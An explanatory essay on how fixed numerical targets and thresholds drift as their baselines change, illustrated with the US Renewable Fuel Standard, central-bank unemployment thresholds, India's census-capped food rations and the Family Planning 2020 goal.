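# Fixed numerical targets and changing baselines

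## What does it mean to set a target against a baseline?

A numerical target is a number that a government, company or other organisation commits to reach, or stay below, by a given date. Its meaning depends on its baseline, the quantity it was set against, such as the size of a population, the level of pollution in some past year or a forecast of demand. The target usually stays the same as the baseline changes, so after some years reaching it may take far more work than intended, or hardly any.

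Suppose a health programme serves 40 million people in a country of 50 million, or 80% of the population. Its managers could set a target to keep serving at least 40 million people, or to keep serving at least 80% of the population. The two targets are equivalent when they are set. Then the population grows to 60 million. If the programme still serves 40 million people, with the same clinics and staff, it meets the first target but reaches only 67% of the population. It would have to serve 48 million to meet the second. Whether the programme has succeeded therefore depends on which target the managers chose.

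### Targets, thresholds, baselines and exposure

OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) describes a target as an objective, usually quantitative, expressed as a value on an established indicator. Managers generally set it at the start of a programme and expect to reach it by a specific time with the resources they have. The glossary describes a baseline as the conditions before a programme or at the beginning of a period, against which evaluators measure change.

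That definition suits an aid project with a clear starting date, but it is too narrow for many targets. Some are set against a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted. Others are set against a comparison group, such as the recent results of similar organisations, which the glossary calls a "benchmark" rather than a baseline. So "baseline" needs to mean any quantity against which someone set a target, whether it comes from the past, a forecast or a comparison group.

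A target is a number that someone commits to reach, whereas a threshold is a number that triggers a duty, a safeguard or a decision when it is crossed. If a ministry promises to inspect 500 clinics by 2030, 500 is a target. A law that requires yearly inspections of every clinic with more than 10,000 patients uses 10,000 as a threshold.

Exposure is the amount of an activity, such as flight hours, years of reactor operation, users of a service, or queries to a computer system. Multiplying a rate by exposure gives the expected count, which is the number of events to expect on average. At a rate of 2 accidents per million flight hours, the expected count is 20 accidents for 10 million hours of flying and 40 for 20 million hours.

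### The forms a target can take

| Form | Condition for meeting it | Example | Effect of a change in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count target | number served ≥ C | Serve at least 40 million people | The required number stays at C; as a share of the population N it is C ÷ N, which falls as N grows |
| Share target | number served ÷ N ≥ s | Serve at least 80% of the population | The required number is s × N, so it rises and falls with N |
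| Rate target | events ÷ exposure ≤ r | At most 2 accidents per million flight hours | The permitted number of events is r × exposure, so it grows with use |
| Base-year target | value in target year ≤ (1 − p) × value in base year | Emit 25% less in 2030 than in 2010 | Growth after the base year leaves the permitted amount alone; a correction to the base-year figure moves it |
| Forecast-based target | value in target year ≤ (1 − p) × forecast for that year | Emit 20% less than the forecast for 2030 | The permitted amount depends on the forecast, right or wrong, and moves only if someone updates it |

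A count target can also be a ceiling, such as a maximum of 350 accidents, and then the inequality turns round.

Climate policy has the most developed vocabulary for these forms, because governments have stated their pledges in nearly all of them. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's *Mitigation Goal Standard*, an accounting manual for countries and cities that set emissions goals, distinguishes four types. Its "fixed-level goal" is a count target, and its "base year emissions goal" is the table's base-year target. (The example of a 25% cut from 2010 levels by 2030 comes from the manual's companion, *Mitigation Goal Standard Exercises*.) In a "base year intensity goal", which combines a rate with a base year, the country promises to lower its emissions per unit of something else, typically economic output. A "baseline scenario goal" is the forecast-based target.

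Most of these convert into one another, at least on paper. Suppose a country emitted 200 million tonnes in 2010 and promises to emit 25% less in 2030. It could just as well promise to emit no more than 150 million tonnes. The two promises stop being equivalent when statisticians revise the figure for 2010. If the country turns out to have emitted 220 million tonnes that year, the percentage target now permits 165 million tonnes, while the fixed target still permits 150 million.

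Under an intensity goal, by contrast, the permitted total depends on future output. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) once let its partner companies choose between an absolute cut and a cut in intensity. According to EPA's *goal setting* page, the second option lets a company allow for increases or decreases in production. A firm can therefore meet the goal while growing, but if it cuts its emissions per unit by 20% while its output grows by half, it emits 20% more than before (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). Greenhouse Gas Protocol warns that an intensity goal may not reveal whether total emissions will rise or fall. It regards base-year and fixed-level goals as the most transparent, since anyone can calculate the permitted amount at the outset and follow progress from the emissions record alone.

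If the baseline is a forecast, planners can freeze it at the start or recalculate it as economic growth, energy prices and other outside influences turn out differently than expected. The manual calls the first a "static" baseline scenario and the second a "dynamic" one. With a static baseline, everyone knows in advance how much the country may emit, but the result mixes effort with luck, because a recession lowers emissions just as a good policy does. Recalculation removes much of the luck and makes the effort easier to see, but nobody knows the permitted amount in advance. I doubt any drafting can remove this trade-off, since an amount cannot both stay fixed and adjust to events. The manual also notes that forecasters may choose less realistic assumptions for a static baseline to make success more likely, since a higher forecast makes the target easier to meet.

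### Four ways in which a baseline changes

In the health programme, the population figure rose from 50 million to 60 million. The increase could have four causes, which require quite different responses.

The number of people who need care may really have grown. If births or migration added ten million of them, the programme's drop in coverage from 80% to 67% is real. The reverse can happen where a population shrinks.

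The shortfall can also come from a failed forecast. Suppose the managers expected 50 million people in the target year and set the target at 40 million, which is 80% of that. Growth from 45 million to 50 million would then do no harm, because they had allowed for it. But if they expected the population to fall from 60 million to 50 million and it stayed at 60 million, they would end up with the same shortfall. The US ethanol mandate had this kind of problem, since its yearly volumes were based on an expectation that petrol use would rise.

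A third possibility is that someone measured the same quantity again. Suppose a new census finds 60 million people where the old estimate was 50 million. No patient has lost anything, and coverage was 67% all along. Statisticians call the editions of a statistic published at different dates "data vintages". Two vintages can give different figures for the same year, as happened with the world's counts of poor and hungry people. Rebaselining means recalculating the baseline, and the target with it, after such a revision.

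Finally, the ministry may have changed its definition of the population that the programme should serve, adding ten million seasonal workers whom it had left out. Coverage of the old population is still 80%. The new percentage does not show whether the seasonal workers had any care before.

All four causes would appear in an annual report as "40 million served out of 60 million". A reader who sees only that figure might demand new clinics when the real cause was a bad census ten years ago. In practice, the causes also occur together. A single census can follow a decade of real growth, correct an old undercount and apply a new definition of resident, and someone then has to work out how much of the ten million each accounts for.

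### What happens to the target

A target may become impossible to meet. If the population of the invented country fell to 35 million, it could not bring 40 million residents into its clinics. More often, the target remains possible in principle but is out of reach for the people who have to meet it.

The target may also become so easy that the programme meets it without effort. If a country forecasts emissions of 500 million tonnes and promises to stay 20% below that, its target is 400 million. A long recession could then bring emissions down to 390 million, and the country would have kept its promise, perhaps without adopting any new policy.

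A single target can be both too ambitious and not ambitious enough if it applies to places with different baselines. Terence Wood, a development researcher, argued this about the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2015, in *Why the MDGs are both too ambitious and not ambitious enough* (Devpolicy, 2013). One target was to cut the death rate of children under five by two thirds between 1990 and 2015. According to Wood, this simply extended the trend of earlier decades, so the world as a whole looked likely to meet it anyway. International reports then applied the same two thirds to each country. Wood quotes Jan Vandemoortele on the effect on countries that start far behind: a fall from 10 to 5 deaths per 1,000 live births is a 50% reduction, whereas a fall from 250 to 200 is only 20%, although it is ten times larger in absolute terms. A cut of two thirds means a fall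 of about 167 deaths per 1,000 births for the country at 250, but fewer than 7 for the country at 10.

But the last few deaths per thousand may be the hardest to prevent, in which case absolute falls make countries that start with high mortality look better than they should. Neither measure shows how hard a country has worked. Still, the record from sub-Saharan Africa supports Wood's complaint. He cites research by Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and Joshua Greenstein, who found improvement in many of the region's countries on many of the targets. Older data allowed a comparison for only some targets, and for those the pace had tended to pick up after the Millennium Declaration. Yet the official scorecard for 2012 rated the region's progress insufficient on all but two targets. Wood wanted a separate target for each country, somewhat above its own past trend.

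When the baseline changes, a fixed threshold usually covers too many or too few cases. Suppose lawmakers set the threshold for the inspection rule at 10,000 patients with large city hospitals in mind. If the population and every clinic's patient list grow by 20%, an ordinary clinic with 9,000 patients will have 10,800 and fall under the rule. Inspectors will then have more clinics to visit, many of a kind the lawmakers never meant to include. If the population shrinks instead, hospitals that the lawmakers did mean to include will drop below the threshold.

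Changing the baseline also means that results from different years can no longer be compared directly. If the health programme reports 80% one year and 67% the next, and the ministry started counting seasonal workers in between, the fall of 13 percentage points comes from the new definition and not from any change for patients. To get a usable trend, the ministry or an analyst has to recalculate the earlier years under the new definition or keep calculating results under the old one as well. Both require the underlying records, which may no longer exist.

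### Goodhart's law and shifting baseline syndrome

Goodhart's law is better known and sounds similar, but it concerns what people do to a measure once something depends on it. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of rational agents, quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original wording from 1975: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the health programme, staff under pressure to reach 40 million might start to count everyone who once signed a register. Gaming of this kind is only one of the four mechanisms that *Embedded Agency* lists, but in all of them the trouble comes from pursuing the measure. A changing baseline can cause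 trouble even when nobody pursues the measure, since the ten million extra people would have been born with or without the target. The two problems overlap when the people who must reach a target also choose its baseline, as with an inflated emissions forecast.

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described shifting baseline syndrome in 1995: each generation takes the degraded state it first knew as normal and measures later losses from there. As people's idea of normal declines, they set lower targets, each of which seems reasonable to them. There is fairly broad, if rough, evidence that perceptions differ by age. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies with 77 measures of how people perceive environmental change. Of the 64 classifiable measures, 55 pointed to higher baselines among older people. This count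 doesn't show how large or statistically secure each difference was, and about 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in primary industries.

The syndrome can also affect official objectives. Whitehead and Hare (2025), in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, give the example of the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. In 2012 the UK's Joint Nature Conservation Committee based its restoration objectives for the area on data from the previous ten years, although historical records show vast ecological changes there since the early nineteenth century. The objectives did not include restoring fish communities.

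## What happens when a target rests on a forecast that proves wrong?

Lawmakers sometimes set a fixed amount that makes sense only if a forecast is right, but leave the forecast out of the law. For example, the US Renewable Fuel Standard requires oil companies to add a set volume of renewable fuel, mostly ethanol made from maize, to the country's fuel supply every year. Congress created the programme in 2005 and greatly enlarged it in 2007, when officials expected Americans to use more and more fuel. Americans used less, but the volumes in the law did not change.

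According to Roll Call's *Inexact Projections Drive Fuel Policy*, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projected in 2007 that yearly use of transport fuel would grow from 145 billion gallons to 176 billion by 2022. Congress set a target of 36 billion gallons of renewable fuel for 2022, about 20% of the projected total. The EIA later lowered its projection for the early 2020s to 120 billion gallons. At that level, the same 36 billion gallons would be 30% of all fuel, although Congress had not voted to raise the share.

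### From gallons to percentages

The target applies to the whole country, so EPA has to divide it among the companies. D.C. Circuit's *Americans for Clean Energy v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, explains how. EPA starts with the year's required volume and expresses it as a percentage of the fuel that it expects companies to sell:

required percentage = required volume ÷ forecast sales of petrol and diesel

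Each refiner and importer then multiplies the percentage by its own output or imports. It doesn't have to blend the renewable fuel itself, because every batch carries tradable credits, known as RINs, and a company can buy as many as it needs.

EIA's *EPA finalizes Renewable Fuel Standard for 2013; additional adjustments expected in 2014* (2013) gives the required volume of renewable fuel for 2013 as 16.55 billion gallons and the percentage as 9.74%, which implies a forecast of about 170 billion gallons of petrol and diesel. A refiner that sold 1 billion gallons therefore needed credits for 97.4 million gallons of renewable fuel. If the forecast had been 150 billion gallons, the percentage would have been 11.0%, and the same refiner would have needed credits for 110 million gallons for the same sales. Green Car Reports' *Ethanol a victim of change as gasoline sales have flatlined* calls this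 "the denominator problem".

While a bad long-term forecast affects how hard the volumes in the law are to reach, an error in the forecast for the year itself changes how much renewable fuel the country gets. Once EPA has published the percentage, companies owe that percentage of whatever they sell. If sales in the 2013 example had come to 165 billion gallons, companies would have owed 9.74% of that, or about 16.1 billion gallons of renewable fuel, which is somewhat less than the required volume.

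### Why 10% mattered

Companies could not easily meet a higher percentage by adding more ethanol to each gallon, because most American cars had engines that were not designed for petrol with more than 10% ethanol. Nearly all petrol on sale was E10, which contains up to 10%. In 2010 EPA had approved E15, with 15% ethanol, for vehicles newer than model year 2001. E85, which is mostly ethanol, needs specially built engines. Few petrol stations sold either blend. The industry called the resulting limit the "blend wall". Once almost every gallon is E10, the country can absorb more ethanol only if drivers buy more petrol or switch to the stronger blends.

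In practice, the market could absorb a volume of ethanol equal to about a tenth of petrol use. The table calculates that volume under four successive forecasts of petrol use in 2014 and compares it with 15 billion gallons, the most that the law lets maize ethanol contribute each year. The programme was not due to reach 15 billion until 2015. The Western Producer's *Rising U.S. gasoline demand offers EPA room to revise ethanol mandate* gives the legal figure for 2014 as 14.4 billion, so the last column repeats the calculation for that volume.

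| When EIA made the forecast | Petrol use in 2014 (billion gallons) | Room for ethanol at 10% | 15 billion gallons as a share | 14.4 billion gallons as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2006 | 153.9 | 15.4 | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Summer 2012 | 131.9 | 13.2 | 11.4% | 10.9% |
| November 2013 | 133.2 | 13.3 | 11.3% | 10.8% |
| September 2014 | 135.2 | 13.5 | 11.1% | 10.7% |

The first three forecasts come from an EIA article reproduced in Schroeder's *Today in Energy Looks at RFS*. EIA documents support the two totals the press reported at the time, 154 billion and 133 billion. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2007* (2007) has no column for 2014, but it projects 9.53 million barrels of petrol a day for 2010 and 10.18 million for 2015. Linear interpolation gives 10.05 million barrels a day in 2014, or 154 billion gallons a year. EIA (2014) later forecast 135.2 billion gallons, 2 billion more than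 it had expected the previous November, so the November forecast was about 133 billion.

E10 could have absorbed slightly more than all the maize ethanol under the old forecast, but under the new one there was more than a billion gallons too much. Companies that could not blend enough ethanol had to compete for credits. The price of a credit had been a few cents until the end of 2012, and it rose to more than a dollar at times in 2013.

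EIA attributed the fall in petrol use to stricter fuel-economy standards, slower economic growth, higher petrol prices and possibly a change in drivers' habits. Some of these were hard to foresee, but the 2007 law that enlarged the ethanol programme also required cars to use less petrol. EIA had prepared its forecast of rising petrol use in the summer of 2006, before that law existed. Congress therefore set volumes that looked feasible under the forecast and, in the same law, made the forecast less likely to come true.

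### The proposed cut for 2014

In November 2013, EPA proposed to lower the total for 2014 from 18.15 billion gallons to 15.21 billion, a cut of 16%. Scientific American's *Why the EPA revised the Renewable Fuel Standards* reports that the proposal also lowered the requirement for "advanced" biofuels, which have a much smaller climate footprint than petrol, from 3.75 billion gallons to 2.2 billion. EPA had often reduced the requirement for one new kind of fuel, but it had never before tried to set the overall total below the figure in the law (Radich, 2013, *EPA issues proposed rule for the 2014 Renewable Fuel Standard*).

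The law lets EPA reduce the total if there is "an inadequate domestic supply", but there was plenty of ethanol in 2013. EPA therefore planned to interpret the phrase to cover anything that affects how much renewable fuel people consume, not just how much producers can make, according to a draft of the proposal quoted by 24/7 Wall St. (2013) that October.

EIA then changed its forecast again, raising its estimate of petrol use by 2 billion gallons. Scott Irwin, an agricultural economist at the University of Illinois, told The Western Producer that EPA could add 200 to 300 million gallons to its target. He thought it should, because EPA had derived the target from the petrol forecast and ought to adjust it when the forecast changed. The low end of Irwin's range is a tenth of the extra 2 billion gallons.

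EPA missed its deadline, and in December 2014 it announced that it would not finish the 2014 standards that year. It issued the final rule in December 2015. By then nobody could change how much fuel they had used in 2014, so EPA set that year's requirement at the volume companies had actually supplied, 16.28 billion gallons, which meant that the industry had met its target by definition.

That volume was also about 1.1 billion gallons more than EPA had proposed to require. Higher petrol use explains only a small part of the difference. EPA seems to have underestimated how much renewable fuel the market could take, which gives some support to the biofuel producers who accused it of giving up too early.

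### What the court decided

Biofuel producers and oil companies both sued over the volumes in the final rule, which the producers found too low and the oil companies too high. On 28 July 2017 the D.C. Circuit sided with the producers on one point, ruling that EPA may not use weak demand to justify the waiver for inadequate domestic supply.

In the judges' hypothetical example, the law requires 10 million gallons of renewable fuel, and refiners, importers and blenders can get that much. Petrol stations can offer drivers only 9 million, and drivers will buy only 8 million. On EPA's reading, the supply would be inadequate and the agency could lower the requirement to 8 million. The court replied that the duty falls on the refiners, importers and blenders, so the test is whether they can get enough renewable fuel, and in this example they can. Lawmakers had also considered a waiver that mentioned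 "distribution capacity" but dropped those words before passing the law in 2005.

The court argued more broadly that Congress had meant to put pressure on the market. Required volumes that rise every year give refiners a reason to make stronger blends attractive, stations a reason to install new pumps, and producers a reason to develop fuels that work in any engine. If EPA could lower the volumes because demand was weak, companies could keep demand weak by doing nothing. On this view, the volumes were supposed to be hard to reach and to push companies past obstacles such as the blend wall.

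EPA answered that the pressure could leave refiners paying high prices for credits while drivers used no more renewable fuel than before. The judges accepted that the concerns about the programme were serious, but they pointed to other relief in the law, such as a waiver for severe economic harm, permission for a company to carry a shortfall into the next year, and a clause that allows EPA to reset the volumes after large reductions. They wrote that Congress would have to fix the programme if it was badly designed.

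The ruling settles what the words of the waiver mean, but not how much of the pressure Congress had intended. The old forecast helps answer that. It put fuel use in 2022 at 176 billion gallons, of which the 15 billion gallons of maize ethanol would have been only 8.5%. If petrol made up most of that fuel, maize ethanol alone would hardly have pushed anyone past the blend wall. But the law also called for 16 billion gallons of fuel from cellulose, the tough material in stalks, grass and wood, and many people expected most of that to be ethanol too. Together the two would have come to nearly 18% of the total.

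Congress probably required the market to go beyond 10% ethanol eventually, even if not everyone who voted for the law realised this. The fall in petrol use brought that moment forward by some years and made maize ethanol part of the problem. The legal argument for market pressure is strong, but it does not show that Congress deliberately chose the amount of pressure that resulted from its mistaken forecast.

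### The separate shortfall in cellulosic fuel

Much of the gap between the volumes in the law and the volumes EPA required came from a shortage of cellulosic fuel. The 2007 law called for 1 billion gallons of it in 2013, but EPA required 6 million, or 0.6% of that, because factories could not make more. The shortage would have occurred even if petrol use had risen as EIA expected.

This forecast also failed, but it was for an industry that barely existed. Even predictions a few months ahead were difficult. EIA explained, in the article that Schroeder reproduced, that production came from so few plants that a delay at one could greatly change the national total. With ordinary fuels, problems at individual plants tend to average out.

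Congress had prepared for this possibility. If EPA expects production of cellulosic fuel to fall short, it must lower the cellulosic requirement to the expected amount. It may then lower the requirements for advanced and total renewable fuel by up to the same number of gallons. There was no such automatic adjustment for a fall in petrol use, which is why EPA tried to stretch the word "supply". The final rule of 2015 used both waivers, and the court's figures show how much each contributed, in billions of gallons:

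| Year | Volume in the law | Cut under the cellulosic waiver | Cut for "inadequate domestic supply" | Final requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 18.15 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 16.28 |
| 2015 | 20.50 | 2.62 | 0.95 | 16.93 |
| 2016 | 22.25 | 3.64 | 0.50 | 18.11 |

Over the three years, the cellulosic waiver accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction. The split between the waivers is only a rough guide to the split between the causes, because EPA also considered weak demand when it decided how far to use the cellulosic waiver. The court allowed this because the cellulosic waiver gives the agency broad discretion. The judges struck down only the 2016 cut of half a billion gallons in the fourth column and left the much larger cut beside it in place.

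### How EPA sets the volumes now

The law sets yearly volumes only through 2022. For later years, EPA must set them together with the Secretaries of Energy and Agriculture, after reviewing how the programme has worked and considering a list of factors in the law. EPA's first such rule covered 2023 to 2025 (EPA, 2026). The second, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), covers 2026 and 2027.

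When EPA sets a volume one or two years ahead, it can use a much more recent forecast than Congress could when it set one fifteen years ahead. The law calls for EPA to publish the volumes at least 14 months before the first year they cover, so the 2026 volumes were due by the beginning of November 2024. EPA published the rule on 1 April 2026, when a quarter of that year had passed, which left it even less to forecast than the law intended.

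DieselNet's *US EPA finalizes renewable fuels volumes for 2026-2027* lists new totals of 25.82 billion credits for 2026 and 25.98 billion for 2027, where one credit stands for the energy in a gallon of ethanol. EPA then raised these totals to 26.81 billion and 27.02 billion to recover some of the credits it had exempted small refineries from supplying in 2023 to 2025.

EPA still converts the volumes into percentages. Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power* gives them as 15.5% for 2026 and 15.78% for 2027, which implies forecasts of about 173 billion and 171 billion gallons of petrol and diesel. The required volume rises by 0.8% between the two years and the percentage by 1.8%, so more than half of the increase in what a refiner owes per gallon comes from the expected fall in fuel use.

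EPA has kept one number from 2007 even though the forecast behind it proved wrong. Maize ethanol and other conventional biofuels can still fill 15 billion gallons of the total, a figure EPA left unchanged to give farmers and ethanol producers certainty. EPA doesn't expect these fuels to supply all of it. Holland & Knight's *EPA Boosts Biofuel Mandates In Final Renewable Fuel Standard Rule For 2026-2027* (2026) notes that extra advanced biofuel will make up some of the volume. Most of this extra supply can come from fuels such as renewable diesel, which do not count towards the 10% limit in petrol.

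The new method has its own weakness, because EPA must also predict how many small refineries it will exempt. Law360's *EPA Grants 29 Small Refiners Renewable Fuel Exemptions* puts the exemptions for 2025 at nearly 1.8 billion gallons. This was more than the agency had estimated, and EconoTimes' *Fuel Retailers Urge EPA To Finalize 770 Million-RIN Biofuel Plan* (2026) describes a proposal to spread another 770 million credits over the other companies. The refiners' trade association, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, has asked the D.C. Circuit to review the whole rule in its *Petition for Review* (2026).

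### Unemployment thresholds at two central banks

A failed forecast made a renewable fuel target too hard to reach. At two central banks, unemployment reached a threshold much earlier than expected, before the threshold could serve its purpose.

After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England kept interest rates close to zero. To assure households and companies that rates would stay low until the economy had clearly recovered, each announced an unemployment rate above which it did not intend to raise interest rates. The Federal Reserve chose 6.5% on 12 December 2012, when US unemployment was 7.7%. The Bank of England chose 7% on 7 August 2013, when British unemployment was 7.8%. Both added conditions about inflation and said that reaching the threshold would lead them to reconsider interest rates but would not commit them to an increase.

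In the projections published with the announcement, most of the Federal Reserve's policymakers expected unemployment to fall slowly, to between 6.8% and 7.3% at the end of 2014 and between 6.0% and 6.6% at the end of 2015. It fell to 6.3%, the middle of the range for the end of 2015, in April 2014, about 20 months early. Other forecasters were surprised too. EIA, which needs an economic forecast to predict petrol use, cut its forecast of average unemployment in 2014 from 7.3% to 6.3% within a year.

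The unemployment rate can fall for two very different reasons, because it counts only people who are looking for work:

unemployment rate = people looking for work ÷ (people in work + people looking for work)

In a town with 92 people in work and 8 looking for work, unemployment is 8%. It falls to 6% if two of the eight find jobs, and to 6.1% (6 ÷ 98) if two give up looking and nobody finds a job. In the United States, the share of adults who are either in work or looking for it, called the labour-force participation rate, fell from 63.6% in November 2012 to 62.8% in April 2014. In April 2014 alone, unemployment dropped from 6.7% to 6.3% while the number of people in work hardly changed, because some 800,000 people left the labour force.

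About 58.9% of American adults had a job in April 2014. If labour force participation had still been 63.6%, with the same number of people in work, unemployment would have been about 7.4%. This calculation overstates how many jobseekers had given up, since many who left the labour force had retired. Even so, it shows that little of the fall in unemployment came from a larger share of adults having jobs.

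Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, had foreseen this difficulty and told reporters on the day of the announcement that the committee would check whether a fall in unemployment came from more employment or from people leaving the labour force. In December 2013, with unemployment close to the threshold, the Federal Reserve said it would probably keep rates near zero until well after unemployment fell below 6.5%. In March 2014 it dropped the number and said it would look at a wide range of information instead. It did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5.0%.

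The Bank of England's forecast was further off. The central projection in its August 2013 Inflation Report had unemployment still above 7% well into 2016, but the rate fell to 7.1% in the three months to November 2013 and 6.9% in the three months to February 2014.

In Britain, however, participation held roughly steady and many people did find jobs. After years of weak productivity, the Bank had expected companies to meet rising demand partly by getting more out of their existing staff. Productivity stayed weak, so companies hired more people for the same output. Output and employment were both growing, but productivity and pay had not recovered, and the Bank still saw room for the economy to grow before inflation became a danger. In February 2014 it replaced the threshold with broader guidance about spare capacity, which it estimated at 1% to 1.5% of yearly output. It did not raise interest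 rates until November 2017.

Both central banks could abandon their thresholds with a public statement because they had set the numbers themselves and had promised little about what would follow. Doing so risked some of their credibility, since people who had used the number as a guide to future interest rates had to learn a new one. EPA could not drop its volumes by public statement because Congress had written them into law.

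## What happens when the population or price level grows and the number stays fixed?

A fixed number in a law or programme can go out of date even when populations and prices grow as expected. India still uses the 2011 census to cap the number of people who receive food rations. American banks still report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold the US Treasury set in 1972. Population growth can also make a target easier to reach, as it did for an international family planning campaign that still fell far short of its goal.

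### India's food rations

Under India's National Food Security Act of 2013, most recipients get 5 kg of grain a month, originally for a few rupees per kilogram and now free. The Act covers up to 75% of the rural population and up to 50% of the urban population. Officials turned these percentages into a number with the 2011 census, which had found about 833 million people in rural areas and 377 million in towns and cities:

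0.75 × 833 million + 0.50 × 377 million ≈ 813 million

The official figure is 813.5 million, or 67% of a population of 1.21 billion. The central government also set a separate share for each state. It used survey data to give poorer states larger shares, according to IndiaSpend's *More than 100mn excluded from PDS*. Rural coverage is 85% in Bihar but 61% in Andhra Pradesh. State governments then decide which households to cover.

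The Act therefore sets coverage as a share of the population, but the number of people covered stays fixed. Section 9, quoted in The Indian Express' *NFSA coverage based on 2011 Census may exclude eligible households*, requires the government to calculate that number using "population estimates as per the census of which the relevant figures have been published". If a census had been held every ten years, the number would have caught up with the population each time.

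The next census was due in 2021. The food ministry told the Rajya Sabha (2023), the upper house of parliament, that the government had given notice of the census in March 2019 but could not carry it out because of the pandemic. In June 2025 the government set a new reference date of 1 March 2027 for most of the country. The limit of 813.5 million will stay in force until at least 2027, and probably longer, because officials must first publish the results.

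### How many people are left out?

In April 2020, when a lockdown had put millions of Indians out of work, the economists Jean Drèze, Reetika Khera and Meghana Mungikar estimated that the use of old census figures excluded more than 100 million people. As Rediff (2020) reported, they applied the 67% to a projected population of 1.37 billion, which gives about 918 million people, 104 million more than the limit of 813.5 million. That limit was only 59% of the projected population.

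Drèze later repeated the exercise with official population projections for 2025. In Scroll.in's *India's census delay is denying millions subsidised foodgrains*, he said that the Act should cover a little over 920 million people. He subtracted a rounded 800 million, based on the 2011 census, and concluded that more than 120 million were unfairly excluded. The gap is about 107 million if the exact limit of 813.5 million is used. The gap grows more slowly than the population because Indians are moving to towns, where the Act covers half of the people instead of three quarters.

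Some of these people still get rations, because some states add recipients at their own expense. *A review of the coverage of PDS* (Khera and Somanchi, 2020) found that more than 400 million people were outside the ration system even with these additions. That figure doesn't measure the census problem, because the Act was never meant to cover everyone. Even with up-to-date numbers, the Act would exclude a third of the population of 1.37 billion, or about 450 million people.

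### The Supreme Court and the government

The Supreme Court took up the problem in a case about migrant workers stranded by the pandemic. In May 2021 it told the central and state governments to give the workers food without insisting on proof of identity, as Down To Earth's *Around 100 million Indians are excluded from the public distribution system* reported. In its judgment that June, the court said the central government might recalculate the numbers under section 9. In July 2022 it asked the government to find a way to reach more people in need than the 2011 census allowed.

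In April 2023 the court told the states to issue ration cards to about 80 million people who were on eShram, a national register of informal workers, but had no card. In March 2024 it added that the states should do so regardless of their quotas under the Act.

In March 2025 the food ministry told a parliamentary committee that it could revise the coverage only after the next census, according to Hindustan Times' *Millions of poor not yet under food safety net, House panel told*. The government also points out that the states have not filled all their places. In August 2026 a minister told parliament that the states had identified 790.8 million people by 8 July, leaving room for another 22.7 million (Business Standard, *States can add 22.7 million more beneficiaries under Food Act*, 2026).

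The ministry has a good case on the wording of section 9, because the Act refers to a published census, not to projections. Its drafters evidently assumed there would be a census every ten years. The argument about empty places is weaker. Each place belongs to a particular state, so a vacancy in one state doesn't help a family in another where the list is full. Even if the states filled every place, the limit would still be about 107 million below Drèze's figure for 2025.

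The number of recipients has been falling. It was 805.6 million in the ministry's evidence of March 2025 and 794.0 million a year later, according to Business Standard's *Govt says 19.5 mn more beneficiaries can be added* (2026). By October 2026 it was 786.3 million, well below the limit, so the old census can't explain the decline. States have been removing names, and Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025) reports that they cancelled 24.9 million household cards between 2020 and 2025. The government attributes most of the cancellations to duplicates, ineligible households, deaths, migration and failed identity checks. The magazine also describes a woman in Mumbai who completed the electronic identity check after several server failures but still lost her card.

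Some of the remaining places go to ineligible people. A study for the food ministry, described in NDTV Profit's *Cars, ACs, Govt Jobs, Yet Getting Free Ration*, covered 51,303 recipient households and estimated that 13.2% were ineligible under their own state's rules. If ineligible households are of average size, they contain about 104 million people nationwide, almost as many as the outdated limit excludes. Better checks could free many places, but often in states that are not short of them. The ineligible share was 39.5% in West Bengal and only 0.5% in Madhya Pradesh.

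In March 2026 the parliamentary committee asked the government to correct the lists and to revise the limits periodically using updated population estimates. Neither measure can replace the other because they address different errors.

### Family Planning 2020

Family Planning 2020 (FP2020) was a partnership formed after a July 2012 summit in London. Its founders included the Gates Foundation, the United Nations and the British and American governments. They wanted 120 million more women and girls in 69 of the world's poorest countries to use modern contraception by 2020. About 260 million already did, so the goal was 380 million users in total.

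The planners set the target far above the existing trend to rally governments and donors. According to Devex, a news service on international development, a 2017 progress report showed that the number of users had risen by 38.8 million in five years, 30% above the historical trend. The trend was therefore about 6 million a year, or 48 million over the eight years to 2020. The goal of 120 million was two and a half times that.

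In India, population growth made a fixed limit tighter. Here it helped, because the goal counted additional users and did not ask what share of women they were:

number of users = number of women × share of women who use contraception

Suppose the number of women of reproductive age grew by 1.5% a year, a plausible rate for poor countries. After eight years there would be 12.6% more women. If the same share of them used contraception as in 2012, the number of users would rise from 260 million to about 293 million. The programme could count those 33 million additional users towards its goal even though coverage had not improved, but clinics would still have had to serve them.

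The estimate of the starting level also changed. In 2017 FP2020 put the number of users at about 310 million, which implies a starting level of 271 million in 2012. In a press release, FP2020 announced final figures of 320 million users and an increase of 60 million, which put the starting level back at 260 million.

This makes progress between the two reports hard to judge. The total rose by 10 million, but the increase since 2012 rose by 21 million. If FP2020 lowered its estimates for all years by about the same amount, 21 million is the better measure of progress after 2017. If it lowered only the estimate for 2012, 10 million is. A goal stated as an increase stays equally hard when the whole series moves up or down together, whereas a goal of 380 million total users would have required 11 million more new users if every estimate had fallen by 11 million.

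FP2020 reached only half its goal because the share of women using contraception rose too slowly. Population growth helped it, and the lower starting level either helped as well or made no difference. The pandemic was not the cause, since FP2030, the successor partnership, notes that the figure of 60 million comes from estimates that predate it. FP2020 had acknowledged the problem two years before the deadline, when it wrote that the hill was "simply too steep to climb", as Devex reported.

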